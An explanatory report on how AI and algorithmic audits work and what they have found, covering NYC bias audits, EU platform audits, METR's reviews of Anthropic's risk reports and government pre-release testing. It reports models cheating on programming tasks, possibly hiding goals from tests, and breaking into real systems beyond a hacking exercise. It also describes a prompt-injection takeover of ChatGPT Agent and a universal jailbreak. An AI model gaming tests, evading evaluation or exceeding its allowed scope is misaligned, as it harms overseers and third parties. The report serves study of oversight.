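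After a TIBER-EU test, the bank receives the findings, without a pass or fail grade, and writes a plan to fix the problems. The authorities then confirm that the test followed the framework. This confirmation is a small audit of the red-teaming. It gives outsiders a reason to believe that the testers did their job properly, but it doesn't imply that the bank is secure.

AI auditors have fewer standards to work from, and international guidance on red-teaming is still being prepared. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives testers a common vocabulary but not a procedure for running an exercise. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, published a practical guide to red-teaming generative AI the same year, though no regulator backs it.

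Pellam could adopt much of the banks' procedure now, including the research on likely attackers and the written repair plan. Scoring would still be harder than at a bank, because judges can disagree about a chatbot's answer.

### A board to write standards and a body to inspect auditors

Manheim and colleagues argue that publishing more fixed standards for AI audits would be harmful, because the standards would be inconsistent and soon out of date. They point out that in less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and create images. A standard written for the first version would not have covered much of what the later one could do.

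Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising audit methods, as accounting boards do with accounting rules. Audits would cover the whole development process, from data collection to monitoring after release, and the company's safety culture. Aviation assessors, for example, ask employees how seriously their company takes safety. Developers, the public and people harmed by AI would all have a say in the standards. They acknowledge that industries have captured such bodies before, and that conflicting national rules can be expensive.

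A board that only wrote standards would not know whether auditors followed them. The PCAOB, the US accounting overseer, writes standards and also inspects audit firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI based on this model. They also want an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialties.

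Kalkar and colleagues describe how the inspections might work. The overseer would review some audits at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had made a credible complaint. It would accept each audit, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and could lose its approval after repeated failures. The overseer would not carry out evaluations itself. A separately governed fund would collect fees from developers and choose their auditors. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, so they have an interest in how the field develops.

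Inspectors in large industries can miss bad audits because they review only a random sample. If an auditor does ten audits a year and does two of them badly, an inspector who picks three at random has only a 53 percent chance of seeing a bad one. Frontier AI has so few developers that an inspector could review every audit, at least at first.

Other proposals combine these functions or start smaller. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a single clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. In May, Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot in which the state can approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards it sets. Companies whose systems pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

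### Fixed standards or none

Suppose a standard required every developer to send its chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests, one message at a time. Pellam could pass every year while attackers moved on to hiding instructions in its assistant's email. It could also train its filter on requests of that type. A fixed test encourages box-ticking, and once a law refers to the test, auditors have little reason to look beyond it. Even accountants, who stand to gain work from AI audits, see this danger. In EY's *AI assessments* (2025), the head of the accounting body ACCA writes that this work "must be more than checklists".

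Having no standards is risky too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls existing assurance work fragmented and largely ad hoc. If every auditor uses a different method, a developer can choose the auditor whose method suits it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could similarly take risky mortgage securities from one rating agency to another until they got a top rating. Without a standard, it is also hard to show that an audit was bad. If Pellam's auditor sent only 50 easy requests, a critic could call that careless, but the auditor could reply that no rule required more.

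The two risks apply to different parts of an audit. Rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and the contents of a report don't depend on how models work, so there is little reason to delay setting them. Manheim and colleagues' objection is much stronger against fixed tests. Brundage and colleagues would standardise the process but let auditors choose their own methods and measures. Kalkar and colleagues would make a test compulsory only once there was evidence that it worked.

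Even the easier part may take time. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that other assurance professions built their institutions over decades. Illinois's first audits can begin in 13 months. A rule requiring evaluators to disclose job offers could be ready by then, but a proven test for sandbagging may not be.

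## What have AI audits found, and have they changed anything?

AI audits have found problems, and companies have corrected some of them. There is much less evidence that audits have made AI safer or hiring fairer. Four audit programmes have enough of a public record to judge.

| Programme | Criteria | Who checks | Main findings | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | A fixed bias calculation with no pass mark | Independent auditors, usually hired by employers or vendors | Few employers publish an audit | Little enforcement so far |
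| EU Digital Services Act | The act's duties for large platforms | Mostly big accounting firms, hired by the platforms | Most duties met, some not | Platforms must plan fixes or explain why not |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic's own claims about risk | A non-profit evaluator | Risk probably low, but evidence often weak | Anthropic corrected and expanded its reports |
| Government testing | Usually no published standard | British and US institutes | Ways around safeguards | Developers fixed several of them |

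### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, employers in New York City may use an automated tool to screen applicants only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains, they must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

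If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. Under an old federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although it may still be sued under other discrimination laws.

The ratio can also hide bias. The city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises this practice for blurring the differences between jobs and between employers. In this invented example, the tool favours men for both jobs, but the combined figures slightly favour women because most of the women applied for the job that was easier to get.

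| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Office jobs | 60 of 300 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Combined | 120 of 400 (30%) | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 1.08 |

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, studied audits carried out under the law and raised further concerns about the reliability of the data and the groups covered. The required calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. (Both work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits.)

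The larger problem is that few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the documents that the law requires from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The 18 published audits may also be unusually favourable, because an employer with a bad ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

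The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to find violators. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its work. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the problems as inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and inadequate checks of the bias audits.

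The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, and DLA Piper advises employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. There appear to be no published figures yet on whether inspections or fines have increased. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that is caught could owe more than $500,000 for a year of use.

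### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met the act's duties, which include telling users why it removed their posts, keeping a public archive of advertisements, and assessing the risks from its recommendation algorithms.

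The European Commission's rules for these audits require reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two usual levels. The auditor gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that meets 49 of 50 duties gets the same overall opinion as one that meets none, so the individual verdicts are more informative. In the first reports, which the platforms published in late 2024, auditors found that the platforms met most of their duties, though often with comments, and gave some negative verdicts.

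The main dispute over method concerns the broadest duties. An auditor can easily check whether an advertising archive lists who paid for each advertisement, but there is no agreed test for whether a platform has "diligently" assessed the risks it poses to elections or children's health. The Commission's rules require each platform to tell its auditor what benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Critics object that this gives the platform a large say in the criteria. An auditor can also confirm that a platform consulted experts and wrote a risk assessment without learning whether its algorithm harms teenagers.

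A platform has one month after receiving an auditor's recommendations to adopt a plan for carrying them out or explain why it won't. The published plans deal mostly with changes such as clearer notices, more complete advertising archives and better-documented internal controls. These changes are real, and next year's auditor can check them, but they provide little evidence of whether users see harmful material less often.

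The first fine under the act came from the Commission's own investigation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over the misleading design of its paid blue tick, problems with its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data. Auditors have to check compliance with all three duties, but the Commission had published its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out, so the audits did not uncover those problems.

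### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has published risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed parts of these reports. The reviews are the most detailed public record of an outsider checking a frontier developer's safety claims.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's view | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | The models might hide bad intentions without writing them down |
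| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Tests might miss hidden goals |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed, using other evidence | Too much weight on a survey of 16 employees |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models as of July | Agreed, as a best guess | Evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research as of July | Agreed | Models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

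METR agreed with the main conclusion every time, but not always because of Anthropic's evidence. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that there was very little risk of the models acting on their own in ways that led to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted this partly because the models were not very capable. They often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.

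METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, relied partly on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks without a major incident. Without that record, METR would have been less confident. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues again agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

Neither reason will last, because models become more capable and a clean public record exists only after a model's release, too late to inform the decision to release it.

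#### What METR found inadequate

METR's most persistent objection was that a model might recognise Anthropic's tests and behave well only during them. In March, METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. It knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In its own tests, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating on programming tasks in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. If Anthropic's assessment missed this kind of cheating, it might also have missed more serious misbehaviour.

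The May review found the clearest weakness. Anthropic's existing tests had become too easy to show what Opus 4.6 couldn't do, so the company relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who thought the chance was 40 percent would have picked that answer, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" would not have shown that the risk was very low.

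Five employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticised the practice of following up only with such employees, because they might feel pressure to change their minds. From the summaries it saw, METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five hard.

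METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own test results and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

#### What Anthropic changed

In the best example of a correction, from 2025, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes its reasoning a poor guide to its plans. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

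METR's drafts prompted other revisions. Its first draft in 2025 listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. In March 2026, METR dropped another 2 significant and 6 minor issues after Anthropic revised its report. These numbers measure improvements to a document, and a company can resolve an issue by explaining its argument better without making a model safer.

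Some of METR's advice did concern safety itself. In March it recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of its programming tool, Claude Code, up from 10 percent, and suggested testing how well Anthropic's review processes would withstand an attack. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has entries for monitoring evaluations and, under limitations, models' ability to recognise tests. METR had raised that limitation twice, but Anthropic also had its own reviewers, so it is hard to say who deserves the credit.

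Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can also reveal problems before the review begins. A small example comes from Anthropic, which disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. It had found these by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff then found a fourth incident while gathering material for a review by METR, which had not yet examined anything. The incident was in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

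#### The acceleration threshold

The November review tested a more consequential claim. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress from what it was before AI contributed much to the research. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

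METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, but that the catastrophic risk was low. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) went further, taking METR's findings to show that Anthropic had crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

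Anthropic had said in a securities filing earlier that week that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models. The review can't fully explain this change, since Anthropic had already begun to change its position. But readers who had seen only the August report would not have known how close the figure was to the threshold.

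#### What Anthropic redacted

In 2025 Anthropic removed small passages from its report, mostly technical details about how it trained its models. METR read the full text and judged the cuts reasonable. The March 2026 report had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought disclosing the redacted text would have added little to public understanding. METR also reworded one minor point in its own review to reveal less about changes in training.

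METR had deeper access for its November assessment, which gave it more secrets to reveal, and the assessment was much more heavily redacted. Readers got a better-informed verdict but had less chance to check it.

METR has become more independent in one respect. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March, May and October reviews, but never did. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analyses that METR produces under the access arrangement announced in October, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

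### Government testing before release

The British and US institutes test models for dangerous abilities and try to defeat their safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of problems the institutes had found.

From May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 before their release. OpenAI gave the institute versions of its models without some safeguards and let it see the reasoning of the model that monitored for dangerous content. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing its software and others by retraining its monitors, and the institute then tested the changes.

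The US institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser and other software on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a prompt injection could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The institute had early access to the product but found these flaws in the released version, so the case is better evidence for outside testing than for testing before release.

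At Anthropic, the institutes found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets many kinds of forbidden requests past a model's safeguards. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. These are among the clearest cases of outsiders making an AI product harder to misuse. But the accounts come largely from the developers, who have little reason to publicise problems they did not fix.

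This testing lacks some features of an audit. The institutes usually have no published pass mark and don't conclude that a company meets a standard. They examine a model and its safeguards, not whether managers followed the company's policy. Much of what they find stays private. A customer who learns that an institute tested a model therefore doesn't know whether the institute was satisfied with it. Developers can also refuse to take part, as Anthropic reportedly did with its latest model in September.

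Testing can itself cause harm. The UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network and, as was its usual practice, left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking for the test. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on the incident in August and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

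### Audits as ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can become a "ritual of verification". Organisations produce the records auditors want to see, the auditors check them, and everyone feels reassured, although the work itself may be no better. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits of frontier developers could become a "checkbox exercise".

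"Audit-washing" means using a weak or narrow audit to make a product look safer or fairer than the evidence supports. The hiring company HireVue became a well-known example in 2021, when it announced that an outside audit had found its assessments fair. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected that the auditor had examined only one narrow use of the software, mainly through documents and interviews. The audit did not cover HireVue's analysis of applicants' facial expressions, which had drawn the most criticism and which the company was dropping.

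Gyges makes a version of this charge about Anthropic, writing that presenting METR as a meaningful check "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". METR's record doesn't fit that description well, because a company that wanted only reassurance would be unlikely to welcome a reviewer who called its evidence inadequate and caught a miscounted survey answer. The criticism is stronger as a warning about the future. METR has always agreed that the risk was low, so nobody knows how Anthropic would respond if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

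New York's law better fits the description of a ritual, because an employer can comply by publishing a number that nobody has to act on. Its defenders can fairly argue that even this number gives applicants, journalists and lawyers information they can use, and that the publication rule allowed Wright and colleagues to count the missing audits. But these benefits support publication more than the audits themselves. Requiring a minimum ratio, results for each job and regular inspections would make the audits harder to treat as a formality.

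### The expectations gap

Even an honest audit can mislead people who expect more from it than the auditor promised. In 1993, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided this expectations gap by cause. Some expectations are unreasonable, such as the belief that an auditor will catch every fraud. Others are reasonable but go unmet, either because the standards don't require the auditor to meet them or because the auditor does the work badly.

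Each part needs a different remedy. A New Yorker might reasonably expect a "bias audit" to stop employers from using a biased tool. The law doesn't require that, and explaining the audit better won't change the law, so the city would have to amend its standard. It would be unreasonable, though, to conclude that Anthropic's models are safe because METR agreed that the risk is low. Clearer reporting would help here, because METR's conclusion covered specified dangers from specified models, and Jurkovic and colleagues thought the evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

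Even careful wording has limits, because companies, journalists and customers repeat the one-line verdict far more often than the list of exclusions. Auditors can reduce the problem by putting the main limitation in the same sentence as the verdict, as METR did in November when it agreed that risk was low but expressed doubt about the threshold. They can also require clients to quote the conclusion in full or not at all.

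### The missing comparisons

Most of the evidence so far is cases where an auditor found a problem and somebody fixed it. These cases show that audits can help, but they don't show how often companies would have found the problems themselves, or how many problems the auditors missed. The best evidence would come from comparing similar organisations with and without audits, much as the Gujarat experiment compared factories audited in different ways.

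Nobody has published such a comparison for frontier developers, and it would be hard to do. If audits halved a developer's yearly chance of a serious incident from 40 percent to 20 percent, a one-year study of five audited and five unaudited developers would still have about a 36 percent chance of finding at least as many incidents in the audited group as in the unaudited one. Developers that volunteer for audits may also be more careful to begin with. And audits can make a company look worse by uncovering incidents that would otherwise have stayed hidden, as Anthropic's fourth break-in might have.

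Researchers have better opportunities elsewhere to measure the effect of auditing. They could compare hiring in New York City with hiring by similar employers in other cities, before and after July 2023, if companies gave them the data. They could also compare platforms just above and just below the EU's threshold of 45 million users. But the larger platforms face other duties as well as audits, so that comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of auditing.

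For frontier developers, it would be more practical to measure how much auditors miss, by rechecking their work or testing them on planted faults. If an auditor found only 6 of 20 planted faults, readers would have reason to doubt that auditor's clean reports, even though real faults may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.
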